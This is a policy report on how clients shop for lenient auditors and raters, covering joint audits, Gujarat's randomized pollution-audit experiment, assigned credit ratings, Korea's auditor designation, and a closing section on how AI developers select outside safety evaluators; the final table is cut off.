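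### How two firms produce one opinion

In a joint audit, two firms plan the work together and divide it between them, for instance by subsidiary or by type of account. Each then reviews the other's work and both sign one report, so each signature rests partly on work the other firm did. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this from a double audit, in which each firm does all the work.

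Joint auditors are supposed to agree before they sign. If they cannot, EU law requires each to give its own opinion in a separate paragraph of the report and state the reason for the disagreement. Investors then learn that one auditor objected, which they would not learn if the company had consulted a second firm privately.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, ask how hard two firms would work in a joint audit. Their model compares audits by one large firm, by two large firms, and by a large firm paired with a small one. They assume that a large firm can gather evidence more cheaply and that it bears a larger share of the losses from lawsuits and damaged reputation if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

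An example with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Suppose each unit of evidence reduces the expected cost of a misstatement by $100. A large firm pays $1 for its first unit, $2 for its second and so on, and a small firm pays twice as much for each unit. Each firm keeps gathering evidence until the next unit would cost more than it would save the firm on its own share of the expected cost.

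| Auditors and their shares of the damage | Evidence from each | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One large firm, 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Two large firms, 50% each | 50 and 50 | 100 |
| Large firm 80%, small firm 20% | 80 and 10 | 90 |
| Large firm 50%, small firm 50% | 50 and 25 | 75 |

In a joint audit, neither firm gets the full benefit of its own work, so each leaves some of it to the other. Two large firms make up for this because each avoids the most expensive units of work, and together they produce the same evidence at about half the cost. If one firm is small, its work is too expensive to make up for what is left undone. Deng and colleagues note that their analysis omits the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could cancel the saving.

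Having two auditors can also give the company a new way to shop. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe an earlier version of the model, from 2012, in which the client plays the auditors against each other and both compete to please it. A company could raise a disputed item with whichever auditor seemed more sympathetic, then use the answer to press the other. The company may also be able to threaten dismissal more credibly than in an ordinary audit, because the remaining auditor already knows the business. A fixed term for both audit firms would weaken that threat.

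### France, Denmark and Britain

France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966 and of all companies with consolidated accounts since 1984. Companies appoint their auditors for six-year terms. A 1993 report found that at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network, so the second was not independent of the first. The profession then banned the practice, and its standards now call for a balanced division of work. But the French market regulator reported in 2011 that some pairs still split the fees very unevenly.

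Denmark required joint audits from 1930 to 2004 without saying how the firms should divide the work, and one firm often billed more than 80 percent of the fees. The country dropped the rule because of the cost and because it thought a single auditor could take a more complete view. By 2009, only 19 of 182 Danish companies still had more than one auditor, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite.

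If second auditors had been protecting investors, Danish accounts should have become worse after Denmark stopped requiring joint audits. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarize two studies that found no effect on abnormal accruals. Audit fees fell, but only in the first year, and mainly at companies where both firms had done a substantial share of the work. One of the studies found no change in total fees when it included non-audit services. The Danish results are better evidence about second auditors who do little of the work than about joint audits in which both firms do much of it.

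France offers a better test of balanced pairs of auditors, but researchers have to compare it with other countries. A study that matched French companies with similar German ones found that the French companies paid higher fees and their accounts were no better. The higher fees may partly reflect other differences, such as France's six-year term for auditors. In Sweden, companies that chose joint audits had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings, but companies with good accounts may be more willing to invite a second auditor. Accruals are an indirect measure of opinion shopping, and none of these results shows how often a second auditor stopped a report that the first would have signed.

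Britain considered joint audits mainly as a way to increase competition. In April 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended them for most of the 350 largest listed companies, with at least one auditor from outside the four largest firms. This is the pairing of large and small firms that worried Deng and colleagues. In 2021 the government instead proposed "managed shared audits", in which a smaller firm would audit part of the group, such as some subsidiaries, while the main auditor kept responsibility for the whole. This would have given smaller firms experience, but investors would still have had only one firm's opinion on the group accounts. Neither proposal has become law.

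### When a second opinion helps

Whether a second opinion protects readers depends on what happens when the two auditors disagree. Suppose auditors review 1,000 sound companies and 1,000 unsound ones, and each auditor independently misjudges 10 percent of each group. With one auditor, 900 sound companies and 100 unsound ones get clean reports.

An unsound company that can hide one auditor's refusal and ask a second has a 19 percent chance of approval, as calculated earlier. If both auditors must sign, the chance is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

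| Arrangement | Sound companies approved | Unsound companies approved | Chance that an approved company is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Better of two opinions, the other hidden | 990 | 190 | 84% |
| Both must sign | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| Both must sign, but the second copies the first half the time | 855 | 55 | 94% |
| Both must sign, but the company can replace one refuser once | 972 | 28 | 97% |

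The auditors in the second and third rows are equally accurate, yet adding another opinion makes approval less reliable in one row and more reliable in the other, where both auditors must sign. But requiring both signatures leaves 190 sound companies without a clean report, compared with 100 under a single auditor.

Showing both opinions partly avoids that drawback. In the same example, 820 companies receive two approvals, and 99 percent of them are sound. Another 360 receive one approval and one refusal, and half of those are sound. A lender can investigate the divided cases instead of rejecting them all. The EU's rule on separate paragraphs would achieve roughly the same result if the auditors reported their disagreements instead of settling them under pressure.

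The last two rows show how the protection weakens in practice. Free-riding brings the result closer to that of a single auditor. Allowing one replacement weakens the protection less, and it lets most of the sound companies that an auditor wrongly refused pass after all. But if companies could keep replacing auditors who refused until they had tried ten, an unsound company would need only two of the ten to approve it by mistake, and the chance of that is 26 percent.

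The same reasoning applies to ratings. The EU's 2013 rules also require issuers of structured finance to hire at least two agencies, which makes it harder to hide a low rating. But a second rating adds little if the agencies adjust their ratings to each other's, as S&P and Moody's did on CDOs before 2008.

Two signatures also provide less assurance if the company picks both auditors for their leniency. Suppose a lenient auditor wrongly approves 40 percent of unsound companies. Two of them together wrongly approve 16 percent, which is worse than one ordinary auditor's 10 percent. If the company chooses one lenient auditor and someone else appoints an ordinary one, the pair wrongly approves 4 percent. Swedish law allows something like this for banks and insurers. The financial regulator can appoint its own auditor to act jointly with the one the company chose.

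## Assigning the rater or auditor

Under assignment, someone other than the party being judged chooses the rater or auditor, so the client can't look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Sweden's rule falls short of this because it still lets a bank or insurer choose one of its two auditors. Few governments have tried assignment. South Korea assigns auditors to listed companies for three years out of every nine. In 2010 the US Congress told the SEC to study an assignment system for structured-finance ratings, but the SEC has not created one. The best evidence that assignment can work comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

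### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which audit firms already had to rotate after at most three years in a row at a plant, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a full audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

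The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes together:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
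3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

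The back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of the plants that chose their own auditors, where the auditors had not expected checks. The researchers could therefore compare reports with true emissions under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at 408 plants.

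Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
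|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The auditors must have been inventing or adjusting readings, because their readings bunched below the limit and the back-checks show no such bunching. If the plants had simply cleaned up only as much as the law required, the back-checks would have shown it too.

Across all eight pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. It also narrowed the average gap between reported and true pollution by nearly 70 percent.

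Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had chosen it. This is strong evidence of catering, because a careless or lenient firm would have treated all its plants alike. Part of the difference may come from the higher fee for assigned audits, since the lower fee may not have covered the cost of taking real readings. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports directly with back-checks, the gap was similar to the overall result but not statistically significant, because they had far fewer readings.

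Average pollution from the plants also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants accounted for the fall, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's use of penalties explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

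More frequent inspections by the regulator had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes a separate test that raised government inspections from about two to about four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis.

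### Which of the four changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They offer evidence on two of the changes and rely mostly on reasoning for the others.

- The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Reports had already been more truthful in the first year, so the bonus was not the only cause.
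- Back-checks probably helped too. After auditors had recently had work back-checked, their reports on plants that chose them also became more accurate, presumably because they realized someone might check those as well.
- Higher pay would probably have done little by itself, since an unmonitored auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the plant.
- Random assignment stops a plant from shopping, but it would not have been enough if the fee had stayed too low to pay for the readings.

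The researchers also argue that back-checks without random assignment would be weak, because plants would still want to hire auditors known for leniency. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A regulator who adopted only random assignment would rely on the part of the package with the least direct evidence.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that results could weaken after two years if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants with assigned auditors still filed no audit, roughly as many as before.

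The result is harder to apply to finance because nobody can measure the true chance that a company will fail. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a few days, but a second accountant or analyst can only make the judgment again, and may honestly disagree with the first.

### The assignment board for ratings

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured finance. The provision became known as the Franken amendment, after Senator Al Franken. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reproduces the text. It would have worked as follows:

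1. The SEC would set up a Credit Rating Agency Board. Investors would hold a majority of the seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member.
2. Agencies would apply to the board to qualify for each category of structured security.
3. An issuer wanting a first rating would have to ask the board, which would pick a qualified agency by a lottery, a rota or some similar method. The board could not consider the issuer's preference.
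4. The agency could refuse the job if it explained why in writing. Otherwise it would rate the security and charge the issuer a reasonable fee.
5. The board would evaluate every agency at least once a year and could give the more accurate ones more work.

The issuer could still buy further ratings from agencies it chose. Suppose it asks five other agencies and publishes the highest of their ratings beside the assigned one. The highest of the five is too high by 1.16σ on average, so an investor who averages the two published ratings overrates the issuer by half of that, or 0.58σ. Investors could avoid this error by relying on the assigned rating alone, and so could a regulator that sets capital requirements.

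Congress changed the amendment before passing the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Section 939F of the act required the SEC to study the idea first, and then to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

DBRS (2011), the rating agency now called Morningstar DBRS, argued that the law required the SEC to act only if it first decided that assignment was in the public interest. Hall (2013), speaking for the advocacy group Better Markets in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, argued that Congress had already decided that it was, and that the SEC had to adopt the Senate's system unless there was a better alternative. The law set no deadline for a rule, so the SEC never had to settle the question.

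The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012. They had received 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. They considered three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to the existing Rule 17g-5 program for unsolicited ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. They worried that issuers would keep shopping through the additional ratings, that some agencies would not join, and that the largest agencies would continue to dominate. Carrier Management (2013) reported that the staff did not say which approach was best.

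The study's main recommendation was a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013 with more than 25 experts. The Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus* (2013) reported that no action seemed imminent. The SEC has not adopted an assignment rule since. The duty was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law.

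The House Financial Services Committee's discussion draft of the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022) would have revived the board and extended its role to corporate bonds. An issuer could have asked the board for up to three ratings, each from a different agency. The issuer could have bought others only after receiving an assigned rating and filing a prospectus. That would have made it harder to sell a security on a favorable rating alone. The draft did not become law.

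### Designation in South Korea

South Korea has gone further with auditors. Under a rule that took full effect in 2020, a listed company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the financial authorities designate one for the next three. The government can also designate an auditor at other times if it has a specific reason for concern. Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act* traces the law to large accounting frauds, mainly in industries such as shipbuilding and construction.

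Ji reports in *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* that 1,469 companies received a designated auditor for 2023. Surveyed companies complained of excessive fees and burdensome audits, while investors said that accounting had become more transparent. Both could be right, since a stricter audit takes more work. But a company that can't choose another auditor has little power to bargain, so higher fees don't prove that the work is better. In Gujarat, the researchers avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

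Companies can ask the authorities for a different auditor. These requests fell by 55 percent, which could mean that the matches had improved or that companies had found the requests pointless. Some companies still complained of poor matches. A new auditor can learn a retail distributor's business quickly but needs much longer to learn an online platform's, and a designated auditor leaves after three years.

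Designated auditors also seem to have challenged their predecessors' work. Asia Economy's *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'* reports that the authorities expected so many disputes over errors in earlier accounts that in 2020 they planned a body to mediate between old and new auditors. That expectation doesn't show how many errors there were, and any new auditor may find old mistakes. But an auditor that did not have to win the client has less reason to overlook them.

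Research has not settled whether designation improves Korean audits. When officials considered lengthening the free period to nine years or shortening the designated period to two, Asia Economy's *[Exclusive] Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* listed insufficient research among the obstacles. Business groups pointed to an international ranking of accounting transparency, described in Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Korea came last of 63 countries in 2017, rose to 46th in 2020 and fell to 53rd in 2021. The rule had barely begun by then, so the ranking is poor evidence for either side. A better test would compare the errors auditors find in a company's first designated year with those they find after an ordinary change of auditor.

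The government kept the six-and-three rule but softened it. Since May 2025 it has been able to postpone designation by three years for companies with outstanding accounting and audit governance. The first postponements went to KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities. Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* reports that postponements will run from 2025 to 2027, before a full review of the system. By 2028 the authorities will have designated an auditor for every listed company at least once.

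The postponements depend on a company having features such as an independent, expert audit committee. A good committee may make shopping less likely, but Lennox's evidence on audit committees was mixed, and a company can meet the criteria without anyone repeating part of its audit. In July 2026 the government also planned to tighten the rules for audit firms. According to Asia Economy, the head of a firm that audits listed companies would need at least seven years of experience in external audits. That could improve the pool of firms from which the authorities designate auditors, which matters more once companies cannot avoid a poor auditor.

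### Objections to assignment

DBRS's letter contains the most detailed case against assignment. DBRS had only about 3 percent of outstanding structured-finance ratings at the time and might well have gained work from a lottery, so its opposition is harder to dismiss as an incumbent's defense of its market share. However, it also feared that the board's fees would keep smaller agencies out.

**Less reward for good work.** If a lottery gives every agency an equal share, an agency gains little by being better than its rivals. The Senate's text tried to avoid this by tying assignments to past performance, but performance is hard to measure soon enough. Suppose two agencies have each rated 500 BBB bonds, and the first agency's default at 0.2 percent a year and the second's at 0.4 percent. The board should expect one default a year from the first agency's bonds and two from the second's, a difference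 that could easily be chance.

Back-checks provide evidence sooner, because another analyst can rate a random sample of the same securities within weeks and the board can see whether an agency's ratings are usually higher. DBRS warned that agencies would then copy whatever methods the board favored, which would reduce the diversity of opinion. The board can limit this by using several back-checkers and by penalizing agencies for differences that are consistently in one direction, rather than for every disagreement. Gujarat's bonus formula similarly averaged the differences across pollutants, so errors in opposite directions offset one another but steady underreporting did not.

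**Poor matching.** An assigned auditor may not understand the client, as Korean companies complained. Assignment could also undo some harmless choices, such as the Alberta financial institution's move to its auditor's Toronto office. The assigner can limit the pool to firms qualified for the type of client. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where learning the client's books is expensive.

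Giving the client a veto would also improve the match, but it would inflate the conclusions. Suppose a client facing five honest judges knows in advance what each would conclude and strikes out the least favorable. That judge's conclusion is on average 1.16σ below the truth, so the other four average 0.29σ above it, a quarter of the inflation the client would get from free choice. Requiring the client to justify its objection, for instance by showing a conflict of interest, should leave less room for this.

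Having a board assign rating agencies can move a conflict of interest without removing it. DBRS pointed out that the board would depend on fees from the agencies it gave work to, and that investors on the board might pick agencies for securities they owned. An assigned agency could also rate generously to win the issuer's other business. The Reason Foundation worried about political pressure, because the government had criticized S&P for downgrading US debt.

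When agencies are drawn at random, the assigner has little influence over individual cases that it could sell. It still decides which agencies to admit to the pool and judges their accuracy, so those decisions need published rules and a right of appeal. A board full of life insurers could prefer lenient agencies as much as issuers do, because higher ratings reduce the capital insurers must hold, so investor control of the board may not be the safeguard Hall thought it was.

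In March 2024 the United States had ten registered rating agencies, and three of them earned 91 percent of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). DBRS expected only four or five to qualify for the board's work. A small pool makes it harder to replace a bad agency, but assignment can still serve its purpose. An unsound applicant that is assigned only one judge has the same chance of approval whether the pool contains four equally accurate judges or forty.

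DBRS accepted an industry group's estimate that the assignment board would cost $300 million to $400 million to operate. In support, it cited the $429 million in regulatory fees that FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, collected in 2010. FINRA supervises a whole industry, so the comparison probably makes the board look too expensive. But even at $300 million, the board would cost about $200,000 per deal, based on the SEC's more recent estimate of roughly 1,480 new deals a year. That is two fifths of the typical $500,000 fee for rating a CDO before the financial crisis. Hall compared the board's cost with that of the crisis, which Better Markets put at $13 trillion, but this assumes that assignment would prevent another crisis. A fairer comparison would use only the losses from inflated ratings that assignment would prevent.

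Investors might trust an assigned rating too much because they see a government-created board's choice of agency as an endorsement. The Senate's text required a disclaimer, which DBRS thought would only confuse people. The danger is real for investors who would otherwise do their own analysis, but it matters less for company audits, which the law already requires, or for ratings that regulators already use to set capital requirements. Publishing each agency's back-check results would help more than a disclaimer, because investors could see how often the assigned agencies were wrong.

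The industry group SIFMA argued after the SEC's discussion that every arrangement has conflicts that regulators have to manage. That is true, but the arrangements are not all equal, because under assignment an agency no longer loses the next deal for giving an unwelcome rating.

### Letting the party that bears the loss choose

A public body is not the only possible assigner. Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed financial statement insurance, in which an insurer that would pay for misleading accounts chooses the auditor. It would work in five steps:

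1. An insurer studies the company and offers to cover investors' losses from misstated accounts, up to a limit and for a premium.
2. The shareholders vote on how much cover to buy.
3. The company publishes the limit and the premium.
4. The insurer hires and pays the auditor.
5. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the cover takes effect. If not, the insurer can refuse it or change the terms.

Suppose a policy covers $50 million, and a more thorough audit would reduce the chance of a full payout from 2 percent to 1 percent. The extra work would save the insurer $500,000 on average, so the insurer should be willing to spend up to that much on it, while managers who feared what the auditor might find would not be. Investors could also learn from the premium how risky the insurer thinks a company's accounts are, which a clean opinion doesn't show. If two similar companies buy the same cover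 and one pays three times as much, the insurer thinks that company's accounts are riskier.

The company can still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer pays for its mistakes, which a lenient auditor often does not. The arrangement depends on the insurer having enough capital to cover claims and expecting to pay them without years of dispute. The insurer also has little reason to prevent losses above the policy limit, which might be $50 million when investors could lose $1 billion. An insurer might also demand too much caution from the auditor, though it would lose premiums by refusing sound companies.

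Life insurers' use of private ratings shows that bearing the loss is not always enough to prevent opinion shopping. An insurer that chooses auditors would need to lose more from a false clean opinion than it earned by attracting the client.

### A design procedure

A regulator who wants to assign raters or auditors has to settle several questions before the first draw.

1. **Who assigns?** A public or nonprofit body should do it, and its members should not sell opinions, need them or gain capital relief from them.
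2. **Who can serve?** The assigner should qualify firms separately for each type of work, by published standards.
3. **By what rule?** A lottery should pick the firm, with better odds for accurate firms and a cap on any firm's share. The client can object only for a stated reason, which the assigner publishes.
4. **For how long?** One deal is enough for a rating. An auditor needs a fixed term of several years, during which the client cannot dismiss it. The firm should do no other work for the client during the term or for some time afterwards.
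5. **Who pays?** The client should pay a fixed fee into a common pool before the work begins. The fee must cover an honest job.
6. **What do others check?** People who do not compete for the first opinions should repeat a random sample of the work from the evidence available at the time. The assigner can add cases that look suspicious, but it should keep them out of the accuracy scores.
7. **What if the client disagrees?** The assigner should draw a second judge and publish both opinions.

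In an invented example of what this might cost, a regulator oversees 100 companies and has ten qualified audit firms. Each audit costs $85,000 to perform, and the fee is $100,000.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 100 audits at $100,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 20 back-checks at $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Assignment office | $700,000 |
| Total | $11,500,000 |

Each company pays $115,000, or 15 percent more than the audit fee alone. The five most accurate firms get 12 audits each the following year, and the other five get eight each. At a profit of $15,000 per audit, a firm that moves into the upper group earns $60,000 more a year.

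Now suppose a company offers its auditor a bribe for a false report. Back-checks cover one audit in five and detect 90 percent of the false reports among them, so the chance of exposure is 18 percent. If exposure bars the auditor for three years, it loses the profit on about 30 audits, or $450,000. The expected loss is $81,000, so a larger bribe could still succeed. Checking half of the audits would raise the expected loss to $202,500 and cost each company another $12,000 a year. The regulator should check most often where a false report would be worth most to the client.

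The regulator should not penalize a firm merely for disagreeing with a back-checker. A firm with ten audits a year would face about six back-checks in three years. If an honest firm and a back-checker disagree 10 percent of the time, the firm has a 47 percent chance of at least one disagreement in that period. The regulator should therefore adjust a firm's share of the work only if its audits lean in the same direction for several years, and bar the firm only if it invents evidence or knowingly ignores it.

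## When AI developers choose their safety auditors

Leading AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, much as bond issuers choose rating agencies. Unlike companies selling ordinary bonds, they also control whether an evaluator can examine the product at all before its release.

### How outside assessment works

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its member developers have internal teams assess which dangerous capabilities a model has and how well the safeguards against them work. Outside assessors can confirm or add to this work "where appropriate", so the developer decides whether to involve them.

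Anyone can test a public product, but a serious safety assessment also needs information that developers keep private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can therefore strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Outsiders often cannot tell who paid for the work, or how much.

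In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a stricter legal requirement. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the proposal.

| Question | Usual practice | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, which must engage at least one |
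| Who pays? | Depends on a private contract | Not specified, but the evaluator may have no financial interest in the developer |
| What can the evaluator see? | What the contract allows | The unredacted risk report, the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions |
| Who decides what to publish? | The developer has substantial influence | The evaluator, apart from confidential information |

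The evaluator would also have to judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and could publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. This would make it harder for the developer to hide an unwelcome finding. But the developer could still choose an evaluator it expected to be lenient, or replace a strict one for the next review.

Independence also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator learns the truth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible.

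### Publishing the best of many scores

The best-known case of selective disclosure by AI developers involves a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by the users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

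If all 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the highest score would have been too high by about twice the typical error. The same calculation applies to honest credit ratings. But the versions surely differed in quality, so part of any gain was real. New votes after release would also have reduced the error in a published score.

Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended keeping the scores of unreleased models private, since the public could not use those models. They had already tightened their rules that spring, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to appeal to voters and differed from the version it released.

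Lawmakers have since begun to require more disclosure of safety tests. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), large developers in New York must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers to report every such assessment of the model, and its results, conducted under their own safety framework. Neither measure clearly covers versions that a developer tested and then discarded.

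### The case for competing verifiers

Several scholars and policy groups want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify AI developers that meet safety outcomes the government sets. Gillian Hadfield developed a version called "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

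Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sets out their reasoning before disagreeing with it:

1. Legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it.
2. Rules written in advance cannot keep up with the technology.
3. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.
4. The government can concentrate on the outcomes it wants, and revoke the license of any verifier that is too lenient.

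Fathom (2026) welcomed the federal bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers while the gap between models' capabilities and people's ability to control them widens. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that has certified the safety of electrical products for over a century.

The argument about expertise is strong, since a verifier can hire specialists and change its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. The argument about competition is weaker, because competition rewards verifiers for doing what their customers want, and their customers are the developers.

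### Weil's objection

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares these verifiers to the credit rating agencies before 2008. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for a lenient one. In this report's terms, he expects both catering and selection. He adds that the problem gets worse if certification protects a developer from lawsuits, because the developer then has a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

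He also doubts that licensing solves the problem. To catch lenient verifiers, a public body would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because checking a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than making all of them, as the back-checks in Gujarat showed. But the checkers must be skilled enough to tell a lenient assessment from an honest disagreement.

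Weil disagrees with UL's admirers about what its history shows. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and they wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, but their customers still demand safe products because they are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Many victims of an AI accident, by contrast, would be neither customers nor users.

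### Making the insurer the verifier

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying:

1. The government sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers are solvent.
2. An insurer examines the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and sets a premium.
3. The insurer monitors the developer and can require it to fix safety problems as a condition of cover.
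4. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, triggers a new review.
5. If the developer causes harm that the policy covers, the insurer pays.

An insurer that underestimates an AI system's risk loses money. Insurers could cover these systems without a history of losses, as they did with satellites and nuclear reactors. They can charge more when there is little evidence about a system's risk, which gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate.

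The incentive is weak for extreme risks, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion, and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

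Weil offers several partial remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them caused, as nuclear operators do under the US Price-Anderson Act. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses. He also argues that many precautions, such as keeping a model contained during tests, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. That is plausible for containment, but the argument doesn't apply to safeguards that matter only in a rare catastrophe.

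He would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. The government would then need expert judgment about the most dangerous systems, a need his proposal otherwise tries to avoid. The solvency check is also harder than it sounds, because the capital an insurer needs depends on how risky its policies are. American life insurers have used generous private ratings to hold less capital against their bonds, and an AI insurer would have a similar reason to understate its risks to its regulator.

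Insurance is still an improvement where losses are large enough to matter to the insurer and small enough for it to pay. A developer could switch to a more lenient insurer each year, but that insurer would bear the risk it had underestimated.

### Safeguards for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists Weil, Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece among its authors, although a listing does not mean that they endorse every claim. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from "shopping for favorable auditors", and several other safeguards. The table shows how each would probably affect the two sources of inflation.

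| Safeguard | Selection | Catering |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial relationships | Little effect, because it does not reveal which auditors the developer rejected | Lets readers discount the opinion of an auditor that depends on the developer |
| Standard terms of engagement | Could help a lot if the developer must name every auditor it approached | Leaves the developer less to bargain with |
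| Waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | No effect | Makes a future job with the developer less of a temptation |
| Other ways of paying auditors | No effect if the developer still chooses | Could help a lot, unless future work still depends on the developer |
| Auditors' freedom to set measures and adjust scope | Stops the developer from picking the easiest tests, but not the easiest auditor | Little effect |
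| A body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation | Removes the most lenient auditors from the pool | Raises the cost of getting caught |

The last safeguard is modeled on the PCAOB. Most studies found that opinion shopping continued after the PCAOB began work, which suggests that expectations for this safeguard should be modest.

The payment proposal is the least developed. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying auditors from a common pool would be one way, but Gujarat combined its pool with random assignment of auditors. If a pool pays auditors but developers still choose them, a strict auditor can still lose the next job.

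### Who selects and pays under the new laws

None of the American laws and bills below has a public body assign a particular auditor to a particular developer.

| Law or bill | Status | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
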